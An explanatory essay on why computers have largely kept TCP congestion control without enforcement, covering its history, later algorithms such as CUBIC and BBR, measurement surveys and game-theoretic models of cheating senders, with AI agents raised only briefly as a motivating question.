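# Why voluntary TCP congestion restraint persisted without enforcement, and whether AI agents would show the same restraint

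## What does TCP ask of a sender, and why is its obedience a puzzle?

TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, sets the rules by which much of the Internet's data travels, including email and most of the web. Since the late 1980s those rules have included congestion control, under which a computer that detects signs of an overloaded network should slow down so that the network keeps working for everyone. Nothing in the basic protocol forces it to. A computer that kept sending at full speed would often take capacity from the ones that slowed, yet for decades most computers have slowed. Engineers and game theorists have offered several explanations. It now matters which one is right for AI agents too (programs driven by an AI model that take actions, such as sending requests to websites, with little human supervision), because they also share services that depend partly on their users' restraint.

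### Packets, queues and the congestion window

The Internet moves data in packets, blocks of up to about 1,500 bytes, which machines called routers pass from link to link. Each link can carry a limited number of bits per second. When packets arrive faster than a link can carry them, they wait in a queue in the router's memory, and once that memory is full the router drops any more that arrive. The link where this happens is the path's bottleneck. The receiving computer returns a short acknowledgment of the data that reaches it, and the sender resends any packet that goes unacknowledged for too long.

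Resending replaces lost packets, but it adds traffic when the network is already overloaded. In *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984), the engineer John Nagle described how this can lead to what he called congestion collapse, a lasting state in which computers send every packet several times and useful throughput drops to a small fraction of normal. He had already produced it by experiment on his own network. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the first of a series of unplanned collapses came in October 1986, when the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits a second to 40 bits a second. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels responded by rewriting parts of the TCP software in Berkeley's version of Unix, and today's rules descend from that rewrite.

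Most of what TCP asks of a sender concerns one number, the congestion window, which is the amount of unacknowledged data the sender allows itself to have in transit. If the window is 10 packets and the round trip (a packet out, its acknowledgment back) takes a tenth of a second, the sender emits about 100 packets a second. A window of 20 would double that rate. The congestion control algorithm, the part of the sender's software that decides how fast to send, works by raising and lowering the window.

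A new connection opens with slow start. Because the sender has no information about the path, it begins in Jacobson's version with a window of one packet and widens the window by one for each acknowledgment. A full window of packets brings back a full window of acknowledgments, so the window doubles every round trip: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Jacobson conceded that this "isn't that slow". Without it, though, a computer on a 10 Mbit/s local network began by sending eight packets to a 56 kbit/s long-distance link at 200 times the speed the link could take, and the connection often never recovered from the resending that followed.

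Doubling the window soon overshoots the available capacity, so the sender needs a sign that this has happened. Jacobson chose packet loss, reasoning that damage in transit accounts for well under 1% of packets on most paths, so a missing packet was almost certainly dropped at a full queue. When the sender detects a loss, it halves the window, then increases it by one packet per round trip. This rule is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. The increases have to continue indefinitely because routers don't signal when capacity becomes free, and a sender can find out only by sending more. The increases are small because queues build quickly and drain slowly, so overestimating capacity does more harm than underestimating it.

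A textbook chapter, UCSB's *Transport and Congestion Control*, gives numbers for one full cycle. A connection with a round trip of a tenth of a second loses a packet when its window is 32 packets. The software sets a threshold of 16, half that window, and restarts from one packet. The window doubles each round trip, reaching 16 after four, then grows by one packet per round trip for sixteen more until it is back at 32, where the connection will probably lose another packet. The whole cycle takes about two seconds. Later software skips the restart when the loss looks mild. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) explains that three repeated acknowledgments of the same earlier data show that later packets are still getting through, so the sender resends the missing packet and continues from about half its former window.

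AIMD also pushes competing senders towards equal shares, though none of them has information about the others. Take two senders with equal round-trip times on a path that can hold 40 packets, one with a window of 30 and the other with 10. Both lose a packet and halve their windows, to 15 and 5. Both then add one packet per round trip until the path is full again, at 25 and 15. After the next loss they halve again and climb to 22.5 and 17.5. The increases leave the gap between them unchanged and each cut halves it, from 20 to 10 to 5.

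Jacobson's own test had messier results, but they showed the same pattern. He sent four 1-megabyte files at once over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Under the old software, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes a second, another got half a kilobyte, and 6 of the link's 25 kilobytes a second were unaccounted for. Under the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the four transfers used the whole link. Two of them got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5, a difference he traced to the receiving computers.

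### Nothing in the path checks the sender

All of this happens inside the sending computer. The congestion window is a variable in its memory, and no packet carries the value. Routers keep no record of who has sent what. Slow start added one variable and three lines of code to the sender, and AIMD added three more lines. Putting the code in the sender made the fix easy to spread. Systems Approach's newsletter article *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* points out that nothing inside the network had to change and few operating systems needed the new code. But whoever controls the sender's software can also remove the code.

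Allman and colleagues wrote a rule against this for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes Internet standards and publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs. Under the rule, a TCP sender "MUST NOT be more aggressive" than the algorithms in their document allow. But nobody is legally required to follow an IETF standard, and the capital letters are a drafting convention. Here, cheating means sending more aggressively than the accepted rules allow in order to gain speed.

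Floyd (2000) writes in *Congestion Control Principles*, another IETF document, that equitable sharing depends on all the competing flows running compatible algorithms. Suppose the two senders from the earlier example start at 20 packets each and one stops halving after a loss. After the first loss, the compliant sender drops to 10, and both then climb until the path fills, with the other sender at 25 and the compliant one at 15. After the second loss, the path fills at about 29 and 11. Each further loss and recovery cuts the compliant sender's share by another quarter.

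A router could prevent this by policing shares, but the ordinary router queue does no such thing. It is first-in-first-out: packets leave in the order they came, and when the queue is full the router drops new arrivals whoever sent them. Every sender therefore loses roughly the same fraction of its packets, and what gets through is proportional to what went in. Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, give the formula. If the link has capacity C, sender i transmits at rate x_i, and the total of all the rates exceeds C, then sender i receives

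x_i × C / (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n).

Ten senders sharing a 10 Mbit/s link can each send at 1 Mbit/s without losing packets, because the total exactly fills the link. If one sender raises its rate to 5 Mbit/s, the total rises to 14 Mbit/s and everyone loses 4/14 of their packets, about 29%. That sender still gets 5 × 10/14, or about 3.57 Mbit/s, through the link, more than triple what it got before, while each of the other nine falls to about 0.71 Mbit/s.

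The formula treats the senders' rates as fixed, so it can understate what a cheat gains. The other nine senders run TCP and respond to the losses. If each halves its rate to 0.5, the total drops to 9.5, the link is no longer overloaded, and the cheat gets its full 5 Mbit/s with no loss. The formula can also overstate the gain, because it counts every packet that arrives, and some may repeat data the receiver already has. A sender with bad timers can waste much of its share on these repeats. Jacobson judged that the behaviour of a sender that resent only what the network had really dropped would be "anti-social but not self-destructive".

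### The puzzle

If all ten reason as the cheat did, and 5 Mbit/s is the most any of them can send, they send 50 Mbit/s in total. Each receives 1 Mbit/s, as it did when everyone was polite, but the queue now drops 80% of all packets. A sender that returned to 1 Mbit/s alone would receive only about 0.22 Mbit/s. All ten sending at 5 Mbit/s is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single participant can gain by changing only its own. The polite arrangement is not an equilibrium, because each sender can gain by sending faster.

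A tragedy of the commons occurs when each user of a shared resource gains by taking more of it, but the resource gets worse for everyone as they all do. The name comes from the village pasture that its herders overgraze. Before the collapses of 1986, Nagle (1985) applied the idea to networks in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, writing that the best strategy for each computer is strongly suboptimal for the network as a whole. In his analysis, a network of at least two first-in-first-out switches with unlimited memory, whose packets expire after a set time, eventually drops every packet under sustained overload. Packets leave the first switch so close to expiring that the next one discards them.

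Nagle thought that voluntary agreements to behave well work among a few players but tend to break down as the number grows. He thought orders from above work badly where good behaviour is hard to define from outside, as it is for a TCP sender. The players are computers running a fixed program, but he did not find this reassuring, because somebody may write the program to serve that one computer. He predicted that commercial competition would bring such tuning, and he already saw signs of it in the software of one popular workstation maker. He proposed that the router keep a separate queue for each sending computer and take one packet from each in turn, so that a sender would gain nothing by flooding the link. Jacobson also thought that only the routers had enough information to enforce fair shares, and he called work on them "the next big step".

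Those steps did not become the general rule, and the number of players grew from thousands to many millions, yet the collapse Nagle's reasoning pointed to did not come. In *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a post dated 7 March 2003 and now on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that the mechanisms ignore users' incentives and that "by any rational analysis, they ought to fail spectacularly". He considered three explanations and doubted them all. Perhaps the average person doesn't know how to cheat, but others could sell the means. Perhaps Microsoft, which supplied most of the software, was choosing for its customers and had an interest in a network that worked, but he then wondered why nobody sold add-on "booster" products that cheated. The third explanation, that people are more altruistic online than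 off, he thought pretty unlikely. He ended by asking his readers for an explanation.

Many readers replied, and most argued that a sender gains less by cheating than Felten had supposed. In CITP's *Reader Replies on Congestion and the Commons*, he accepted part of this but maintained that his question stood. He thought a sender could still gain something by skipping slow start or backing off more slowly than normal, and that if even some users had an incentive to cheat, there should be more cheating than anyone saw. Two readers suggested that network operators would drop cheaters' packets if the practice spread. Felten answered that the greedy course would then be to cheat now and stop when the operators fought back, and users weren't doing that either. In another post, CITP's *Discrimination, Congestion, and Cooperation*, he attributed compliance to "a sort of social contract" among users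 and software vendors, sustained partly by a sense that the burden is shared fairly. Calling it a contract does not explain why it holds among strangers who would never find out who had broken it.

Christos Papadimitriou, a theoretical computer scientist, asked which game has TCP's congestion control as its Nash equilibrium, rather than why senders depart from what theory predicts. If such a game exists and resembles the one senders are really playing, their obedience can be explained without altruism. He later joined Akella, Seshan and colleagues in a formal analysis of selfish TCP senders. His question is also useful outside the mathematics, because most proposed explanations in effect claim that the ten-sender example has the wrong players or the wrong payoffs.

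Five such explanations recur, and more than one may be true:

- A few operating-system vendors wrote the code and set the defaults, so that the choice to cheat never reached most users.
- IETF standards made restraint the normal way to build a sender, and engineers followed them without anyone having to enforce them.
- A sender that ignores congestion harms its own connection, through lost packets and long queues, often on a link that only its owner uses.
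- Cheating gains too little to be worth the trouble, because many transfers are short or run at a speed that the network does not limit.
- The companies and programmers able to cheat on a large scale would lose their good name if others caught them at it.

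## How much of the restraint has survived?

A sender can show restraint in three ways, and some have lasted better than others. It can slow down when the network is congested, by whatever method. It can be TCP-friendly, taking no more bandwidth than a standard TCP connection would in the same circumstances. Or it can run the standard algorithm itself, Jacobson's AIMD, which halves the window in response to congestion. Almost every web server that researchers have managed to test still slows down. Several of the largest companies no longer keep all their traffic TCP-friendly. Most servers ran the standard algorithm in 2001, but only a minority do now.

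A sender can slow down after every loss and still take more than its share. Suppose the earlier pair of senders share a path that holds 40 packets, and one cuts its window by 30% after each loss while the other halves its window. They settle into a cycle where the path fills when the first has 25 packets in transit and the second has 15. The next loss takes them to 17.5 and 7.5, and each adds 7.5 before the path is full again. A sender that never cut its window would push the other's share towards zero, whereas the 30% cut leaves the other sender with three quarters of its equal share.

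### From one algorithm to many

An early check, Padhye and Floyd's *On Inferring TCP Behavior* (May 2001), tested 4,550 web servers. Their tool requested a web page from each, withheld acknowledgments as if packets had gone missing, and inferred the server's rules from its reaction. About 82% ran Tahoe, Reno or NewReno, three successive versions of Jacobson's algorithm. The standard then let a sender begin a connection with two packets, and an experimental extension allowed up to four. Of the 4,264 servers that gave a clear result, 143 began with five or more. Administrators could change this setting on some systems, so a few may have raised it on purpose.

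Medina, Allman and Floyd (2005), in *Measuring the Evolution of Transport Protocols in the Internet*, surveyed a much larger set of servers but could not identify the congestion control algorithm on more than half of them. By 2011, a survey of 5,000 servers found the standard algorithm on only 12% and a newer one called CUBIC on 22%.

One engineering reason for moving away from the standard algorithm was that it recovers slowly from losses on fast, long-distance connections. A connection at 10 Gbit/s with a round trip of a tenth of a second needs a window of about 83,000 packets. The standard algorithm halves that window after a loss and then adds one packet per round trip, so it takes about 70 minutes to get back to full speed. CUBIC cuts its window by about 30%, climbs quickly back towards the size at which it last lost a packet, and stays near that size for a while before growing further.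 At low speeds, its designers made it grow more slowly than the standard algorithm to offset the smaller cut. Brown and colleagues note that even the strongest early advocates of TCP-friendliness accepted that it could not hold at very high speeds.

BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, is a bigger departure. Reno and CUBIC are loss-based, meaning that they raise the window until a queue overflows, so they routinely fill queues. BBR instead estimates the path's capacity and delay, and alternates between probing for more capacity and draining the queue that the probe created, as Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues summarise it in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*. The capacity estimate is the fastest delivery rate measured in the last ten round trips. The delay estimate is the shortest recent round trip, when the queue was presumably empty. Their product is the amount of data the path holds with no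 queue, which is 500 kilobytes for a path of 100 Mbit/s and 40 milliseconds. BBR sends at about the estimated rate and caps its unacknowledged data at twice that amount. The first version does not slow down for a single lost packet. It does slow down when capacity falls, but only after about ten round trips, once the old, faster measurements have expired.

BBR spread quickly. For *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019), Mishra, Sun and colleagues tested the 20,000 most popular websites, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa, between July and October 2019. To identify each site's congestion control algorithm, they downloaded a large page many times from Ohio, Paris, Mumbai, Singapore and São Paulo, dropped a packet, cut the available bandwidth, and counted the packets that arrived in each round trip. They found BBR on 18% of the sites, second only to CUBIC, and on a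 quarter of the top 250.

Two more surveys followed in 2023. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) tested the Alexa list again from the same five regions, using a gentler tool that adds delay and tracks how much data is in transit. *CCAnalyzer* (Ware, Philip and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,000 popular sites from Google's Chrome browser data. Its tests, run from Wisconsin, forced each download through a slow switch and recorded how the switch's queue filled and emptied.

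The table below gives each algorithm's share of all the sites in a survey. Algorithms not listed make up the rest of each row. The last column includes sites that blocked the test, served pages too small for it, or ran something the researchers could not match to a published algorithm.

| Survey data | Sites | Tahoe, Reno or NewReno | CUBIC | BBR, all versions | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
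| 2001, Padhye and Floyd | 4,550 | 82% | – | – | 18% |
| 2004, Medina and colleagues | 84,394 | 33% | – | – | 67% |
| 2011 survey | 5,000 | 12% | 22% | – | 33% |
| 2019, Mishra and colleagues | 20,000 | 1% | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| 2023 with Nebby, Mishra and colleagues | 20,000 | 11% | 41% | 11% | 24% |
| 2023 with CCAnalyzer, Ware and colleagues | 10,000 | under 0.1% | 4% | 29% | 66% |

The rows before 2019 are out of date, and the newest are three years old. Some of the differences between rows come from the measurement tools. NewReno only appears to die out by 2019 and then return, because nearly half of the sites that ran it in 2023 had been unidentifiable in the earlier census, and many of the others were new to the list. The 11% for BBR is an average over five regions, ranging from 15.5% in Ohio to 6.4% in São Paulo. Amazon's site, for example, used BBR everywhere except Mumbai, where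 it used CUBIC.

Two 2023 surveys disagree about BBR. Using Nebby, Mishra and colleagues found that many sites hosted by Cloudflare had gone back from BBR to CUBIC since 2019. Using CCAnalyzer, Ware and colleagues identified BBR on 1,595 Cloudflare sites and CUBIC on six. They also found BBR on most of the sites they could test at Akamai, another company that stores and delivers other firms' websites, whereas Nebby's results pointed to an undocumented algorithm there. Simple misidentification is an unlikely cause, because Nebby was 96.7% correct and CCAnalyzer 100% correct on servers whose algorithm the researchers had set. Akamai had told the 2019 team that its servers run several algorithms and can switch between them in the middle of a connection, so two tests of the same Akamai site could give different results and both be right.

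CCAnalyzer's high figure for BBR also reflects decisions by very few companies. Of the 2,839 sites where it found the first version of BBR, 93% belonged to customers of Cloudflare, Akamai or Amazon's delivery network. All 102 sites where it found the third version were on Google's delivery network. Most sites outside such networks were not tested, because they were too far from Wisconsin or did not respond.

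A count of sites is a poor guide to traffic because a few companies send so much of it. The 2019 census estimated that BBR carried at least 40% of the world's Internet traffic, based on an industry report that put Google's share at about 39%. A later edition put it at 14%. Using the later figures, the nine biggest senders that Nebby identified sent about 21% of all traffic with BBR, 14% with NewReno, 11% with CUBIC and 11% with the Akamai algorithm. The remaining 43% or so came from outside the nine. BBR's share is clearly large, but the 40% estimate is too unreliable to cite as current.

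Newer work has tested BBR's performance as well as its spread. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) reports that downloads across a campus network averaged 905 Mbit/s with the first version of BBR and 860 Mbit/s with CUBIC. It also reports more delay with BBR, though still less than a millisecond.

### Do the servers still slow down?

The 2019 census has the most useful evidence because its tool tested how sites responded to both a lost packet and a drop in capacity. By the strict 1988 reading, in which a lost packet means congestion, the results look poor. About 3,550 sites running the ordinary version of BBR did not react to the loss, and neither did another 1,753 sites with unidentified algorithms. Together, these sites made up 27% of the list.

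Most of those sites responded to the drop in capacity. BBR does so by design, and 1,103 of the unidentified sites, all of them Akamai's, kept their windows at a fixed multiple of what the path could hold, so their windows shrank when capacity fell. In total, about 18,000 of the 20,000 sites, or 90%, reacted to loss or to reduced capacity. Another 1,302 never took part, often because they had protection against repeated requests. For the remaining 650, about 3%, the researchers saw no reaction to loss and couldn't tell whether the sites reacted to capacity.

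Some of the 650 sites may be unrestrained. The congestion window of zhihu.com, a Chinese question-and-answer site, grew very large and stayed that way through the packet loss and the change in bandwidth. But the test dropped only one packet, and the researchers pointed out that a sender might ignore one loss and react to several. Another 157 of the sites belonged to Akamai and probably ran the same algorithm as Akamai's other 1,103 sites.

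In 2023, Nebby recorded Akamai-hosted sites, including Apple's and Hulu's, sending at a fixed rate for 10 to 20 seconds and then backing off. Neither dropped packets nor a bandwidth limit triggered the pauses, and neither the delay nor the capacity of the path seemed to determine the rate. TikTok, which Akamai did not host, behaved similarly. If these senders ignore the state of the path, a sizeable part of the Internet's traffic no longer shows even the weakest form of restraint. But a company that capped each transfer below the path's capacity would produce much the same trace without causing congestion. CCAnalyzer also found BBR at Akamai, which counts against the idea that these senders ignore the path. The question will stay open until someone tests the servers on a path too slow for their chosen rate.

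### The claim that TCP-friendliness has lapsed

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2024 that TCP-friendliness is "no longer adhered to by the major Internet actors". As evidence, they cite BBR, an algorithm they classify as TCP-unfriendly, which Google, Amazon, Akamai, Dropbox and Spotify have adopted for significant portions of their traffic. BBR became normal within a few years, and the lack of resistance to its deployment concerns them more than how unfair it is.

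Google maintains that newer versions of BBR are fairer than the first. According to Brown and colleagues, other researchers dispute this, and the third version, BBRv3, is still not TCP-friendly. *To Adopt or Not to Adopt L4S-Compatible Congestion Control?* (2024) reports that BBRv3's own developers did not consider it ready for widespread deployment because of how it coexists with other traffic and handles loss. Nebby's measurements showed, and Google confirmed, that Google's own sites were already running BBRv3 in June 2023. Outside Google, the newer versions spread slowly. Most early adopters that still used BBR in 2023 were on the first version, and only about 5% of sites on the second had upgraded from the first.

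The phrase "major Internet actors" is too broad, though. Netflix tried BBR on its website in March 2019, switched back to CUBIC in April, and has delivered most of its video with a version of NewReno. Facebook and Disney+ used CUBIC in 2023. Some of the largest senders on the Internet therefore still voluntarily run the algorithms that TCP-friendliness assumes. Mishra and colleagues also reject the reasoning behind the complaint. They argue in the Nebby paper that critics who judge BBR by throughput alone define fairness too narrowly, because CUBIC and BBR have continued to share the Internet. The same group had predicted that the two would end up in a stable mixture.

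Services can coexist without sharing a link fairly. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, ran popular services against one another over the same link. In the worst case on a moderately slow link, one file-distribution service left its competitors with 16% of their fair share. That case is a poor guide to the typical one, but it shows that a service in everyday use can take far more than a TCP-friendly one would.

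### What the surveys cannot see

All these surveys test web servers because, as Padhye and Floyd explained in 2001, a web server will answer anyone and most data flows from servers to users. Researchers can't probe a stranger's laptop or phone in the same way. Medina and colleagues did observe the clients that visited their own web server, but such surveys are rare. Surveys of web servers can therefore miss the algorithms used for uploads. The Nebby survey did not find Copa, an algorithm that Meta has written about using, on any website, including Facebook's. Meta reportedly uses it only for data that users send to the company.

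The surveys also identify which algorithm is in use without showing how its owner has tuned it. Many companies now use QUIC, a newer protocol that does TCP's job inside the application instead of the operating system, which makes the algorithm easier to modify. The Nebby team compared QUIC implementations with the Linux versions of the same algorithms, on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. The CUBIC that Mozilla wrote for its QUIC software scored 0, yet the classifier still labelled it CUBIC 88% of the time. A low score can mean that an implementation is either gentler or more aggressive than the original. Mishra (2024), in *Understanding the Modern Internet's Heterogeneous Congestion Control Landscape*, found that the CUBIC in Google's Chromium browser code was more aggressive because it behaved like two connections at once. It moved back towards the Linux version when he set it to behave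 like one.

Opening several real connections has a similar effect. In the Nebby tests, Netflix's player opened as many as five connections at a time and YouTube's as many as six. Five NewReno connections can take about five times the share of a congested link that a single connection would get, even though each follows the standard, and a survey would record them as compliant.

### Has congestion collapse come back?

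Indirect evidence suggests that congestion collapse has not returned, though no survey of algorithms can settle the question. *Evolution of NDT*, from M-Lab, a project that runs a public Internet speed test, reports that performance has risen over the long term "almost everywhere, almost all the time". A lasting collapse on the scale of 1986 across many networks would be hard to reconcile with that trend, although a short or local one could go unnoticed. The 2019 census likewise observed that nothing seemed to have broken as BBR spread, but warned that this was no guarantee.

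Brown and colleagues think TCP-friendliness is dead, but they say every proposed algorithm they know of avoids sustained heavy loss. BBR can lose many packets when capacity suddenly drops, but it then adjusts. The only realistic exception they allow is a deliberate flooding attack. Their judgment is about designs, so badly written software could still cause sustained heavy loss.

M-Lab's trend cannot show how much restraint contributed to the rise in speeds. M-Lab lists faster links, new users with better connections and improvements to its own servers among the causes, along with upgrades to TCP. If capacity grew quickly enough, speeds would have kept rising even if senders became less considerate.

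## Does game theory predict that senders will cheat?

Game theory predicts cheating for the kinds of TCP that most computers were running by the early 2000s. In the simplest model of competing senders, each gets the most by switching its congestion control off, yet nearly all have kept it on. To explain this, researchers have assumed that senders ignore small gains, that cheats face retaliation, or that senders choose only between two algorithms that both slow down. Each assumption produces some restraint in the model but is hard to confirm on the real Internet.

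### The 2002 TCP game

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2002) studies a game among selfish connections that share a bottleneck. Each connection chooses α, the number of packets it adds to its window per round trip, and β, the fraction of the window it keeps after a loss. Jacobson's rules set α to 1 and β to one half. The payoff is goodput, the data a connection transfers minus whatever it had to resend. The paper uses analysis and simulation to look for the game's Nash equilibria and to examine whether the network would still run efficiently there.

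The answer depended on how TCP repairs losses. With Reno and ordinary first-in-first-out queues, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. Reno recovers poorly from losing several packets in one window and often has to stop until a timer expires, so a sender that transmits too aggressively tends to stall itself. A later extension called SACK (selective acknowledgment) removes most of that penalty, because the receiver reports exactly which packets have arrived and the sender can repair many losses without stopping. With SACK, the equilibria were very inefficient, both with ordinary queues and with RED, a scheme in which routers drop a few packets at random before the queue fills.

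Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, set out the payoff for SACK. If the bottleneck has capacity c, and A is the sum of the other connections' increases, connection i receives

c × α_i / (A + α_i).

This is the formula for a first-in-first-out queue with α in place of the sending rate. Ten connections with α at 1 get 10% of the link each. If one raises its α to 2 while the others stay at 1, it gets 2/11, or 18%, and at 10 it gets 10/19, or 53%. A higher α always gets a larger share, so at equilibrium α grows without limit if β is fixed. If α is fixed instead, β goes to 1, which means that the window never shrinks, and in both cases the connection has switched off congestion control.

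The prediction failed. Christin and colleagues pointed out that SACK and NewReno, which has similar equilibria, already carried an overwhelming majority of Internet traffic in 2004, and misbehaving senders had not caused a collapse. Reno's weakness may help explain why the network stayed stable in its first decade, but it can't explain why restraint continued after Reno was replaced. It also doesn't fully explain restraint during that decade, because selfish senders could reach an efficient equilibrium, one that wastes little capacity, without keeping Jacobson's values.

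The prediction also depends on the routers. Shenker argued in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that the result of selfish sending depends crucially on the order in which switches serve packets. Akella and colleagues found that a small change to routers could make the equilibria efficient again without a separate queue for every sender. Their remedy builds on CHOKe, a scheme in which the router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. This check, which ordinary queues lack, is most likely to catch a connection that fills the queue.

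### The path to everyone cheating

An equilibrium describes where selfish choices end up, but not how they get there. López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues (2005) calculated payoffs for every mixture of polite and cheating senders in *A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons*. Their model divides time into rounds with one slot per sender. A polite sender transmits only in its own slot, while a cheat transmits in each slot with a fixed probability. When packets collide, the router keeps one at random.

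Suppose there are ten senders and cheats transmit in every slot. While all ten are polite, each gets 10% of the link. The first cheat raises its share to 55% and leaves the others with 5% each. With five cheats, each cheat gets 18% and each polite sender 1.7%. With nine, each cheat gets 11% and the last polite sender 1%. That sender could increase its share tenfold by cheating, whereas the first cheat's share grew only five and a half times. By this measure, the incentive to cheat grows as cheating spreads, so a little cheating should lead to a lot. That hasn't happened, even though real TCP senders would slow down more than the polite senders in this model, which should make cheating even more attractive.

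López and colleagues call a game a tragedy of the commons if a polite player always gains by switching to cheating and everyone is worse off when all cheat than when all are polite. The example meets the first condition but not the second, because each sender is back to 10% once all ten cheat. Cheating leaves everyone worse off only if it wastes capacity as well as redistributing it. This happens mainly through duplicate packets, which López and colleagues include in a fuller version of the model.

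### Cheating without changing TCP

Akella and colleagues suggested that users might not cheat because altering their machines' software is technically difficult. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) models players who don't need to alter it. They all run standard TCP, but each chooses how many connections to open at once. Download programs such as FlashGet were already opening several connections at once for ordinary users.

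Opening another connection always raises a user's share, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to open as many as the system allows. The link stays full, but losses rise. If a fraction p of packets is lost, senders have to transmit C/(1 − p) to fill a link of capacity C, which is twice the capacity at 50% loss and ten times at 90%. The waste grows without limit as the permitted number of connections rises. Reno does not prevent this because it penalizes each connection separately, and the user can open more.

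Zhang and colleagues then subtracted from each user's payoff an amount proportional to everything it sends, including the packets that routers drop. This change bounds the waste and gives the model a single equilibrium, to which it returns after a small disturbance. Once the number of users passes a threshold, each opens only one connection, so the model does produce restraint on the most crowded links.

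Whether the cost explains senders' restraint depends on what it represents, and Zhang and colleagues offer two readings. If it represents users' concern for the network, the model assumes the restraint it is supposed to explain. If it is a real expense to the sender, the argument works for a machine on a slow or metered line but is weak for one with capacity to spare. Video players opened a handful of connections in the Nebby tests, which would fit a modest cost, but the players' designers may have had other reasons for stopping there.

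### Gains too small to bother with

Christin and colleagues kept the 2002 payoffs but relaxed the idea of equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, a player can gain at most a small amount ε by changing its own choice. Players may forgo that gain because they are content to come close to the best result, or because switching isn't worth the trouble, such as having to modify a machine.

Start with n connections, all using the standard α of 1, so that each gets c/n. Let one raise its α by K. Its share becomes c(K + 1)/(n + K), and its gain is

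c(K + 1)/(n + K) − c/n = (cK/n) × (n − 1)/(n + K).

The last fraction is always below 1, so the gain is always less than cK/n. If ε is at least cK/n, no connection would gain enough to switch, and standard TCP is an ε-equilibrium. The bound shrinks as n grows, so on a link with many connections even a little inertia would be enough to keep everyone on the default.

With n = 100 and K = 9, the bound is 9% of the link and the actual gain is 8.2%. That gain may be small relative to the whole link, but it raises the cheat's share from 1% to 9.2%, so the cheat's download finishes in about a ninth of the time. The table shows the same change, from α = 1 to α = 10, for different numbers of connections.

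| Connections on the link | Share before | Share after | Gain, as part of the link | Speed-up for the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 83% | 50% | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 43% | 5.3 times |
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 8.2% | 9.2 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 10 times |

As more connections use a link, a cheat's gain shrinks as a fraction of the link's capacity but grows relative to the speed it would get without cheating. On a 10 Gbit/s link with 10,000 connections, the gain is less than a thousandth of capacity, yet the cheat's speed rises from 1 Mbit/s to about 10. Users care about their own speed, so the argument that cheating gains little is least convincing on busy links, where the gain is the smallest fraction of capacity.

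The argument also depends on the limit K. Christin and colleagues find that without a limit, ε must be at least c, the whole link, and then any behaviour counts as an equilibrium. They justify the limit by supposing that a user who can't see the state of the whole network would raise α in small steps and watch the result. But nothing stops such a user from taking another step. In the example with 100 connections, raising α by 9 at a time takes the cheat's share of the link from 1% to 9.2%, then 16%, then 22%. Each gain is below 9% of the link, so a user who ignored gains that small would never start. One who kept going would have half the link after eleven steps.

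The switching-cost reading is stronger, because many people would not modify an operating system to speed up a download. But a company that writes its own server software can modify it once and gain on every transfer, so switching costs should restrain such companies less than households.

### Restraint under threat of retaliation

These models treat the contest as a single round. *Architectural innovation* (Avramopoulos, 2012) repeats it indefinitely. In its example, two connections share a link with 100 units of capacity, and in each round each connection runs either TCP or a protocol with no congestion control. If both run TCP, they get 50 each. If one cheats, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both cheat, congestion collapse leaves them with 15 each.

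In a single round, a connection does better by cheating whatever the other does. It gets 90 instead of 50 if the other doesn't cheat, and 15 instead of 10 if the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 15 each instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can change the result, because each player can base its next move on what the others did. In the strategy Avramopoulos considers, a player runs TCP as long as all the others ran it in the previous round, and otherwise stops running it.

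Whether this holds cheating back depends on how much the players care about the future. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit received in the next round. Permanent restraint is worth 50 + 50d + 50d² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − d). A player that cheats gets 90 once and then 15 in every later round, worth 90 + 15d/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much when

d ≥ (90 − 50)/(90 − 15) ≈ 0.53.

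The players need only value the next round a little over half as much as the present one. This is easy if a round lasts seconds or even days, so impatience is not the argument's weak point.

The calculation assumes that the punishment never ends. If two players copy each other's last move, the punishment can end, so a cheat can alternate between cheating and TCP, collecting 90, 10, 90, 10. That averages 50, the same as steady restraint, but the 90 comes first, so any player with d below 1 would rather alternate. With these payoffs, two players need a harsher rule than copying to sustain restraint. With three or more players, Avramopoulos's strategy is harsh enough, because the players who retaliate see one another retaliating and never return to TCP. But a single cheat or faulty machine then ends restraint for everyone on the link. In practice, the 143 web servers that broke the opening limit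 in Padhye and Floyd's survey did not set off a general abandonment of congestion control.

The players would also have to know who cheated, and the model assumes that they see one another's moves after each round. A real TCP sender detects only lost and delayed packets, and these look much the same whether one cheat or ten senders that follow the rules have joined the link. Many connections also end within seconds, and the next ones on the link may belong to strangers, so there may be no later round to punish anyone in.

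Large companies can watch one another more easily. They are few, they stay in business for years, and outside researchers have identified the algorithms that many of them run. Avramopoulos therefore interprets the result in terms of companies rather than connections, and postulates that content providers hold back because they expect other providers to retaliate. He documents no case of retaliation. If the threat worked, BBR should have met resistance, but Brown and colleagues were troubled by the lack of it.

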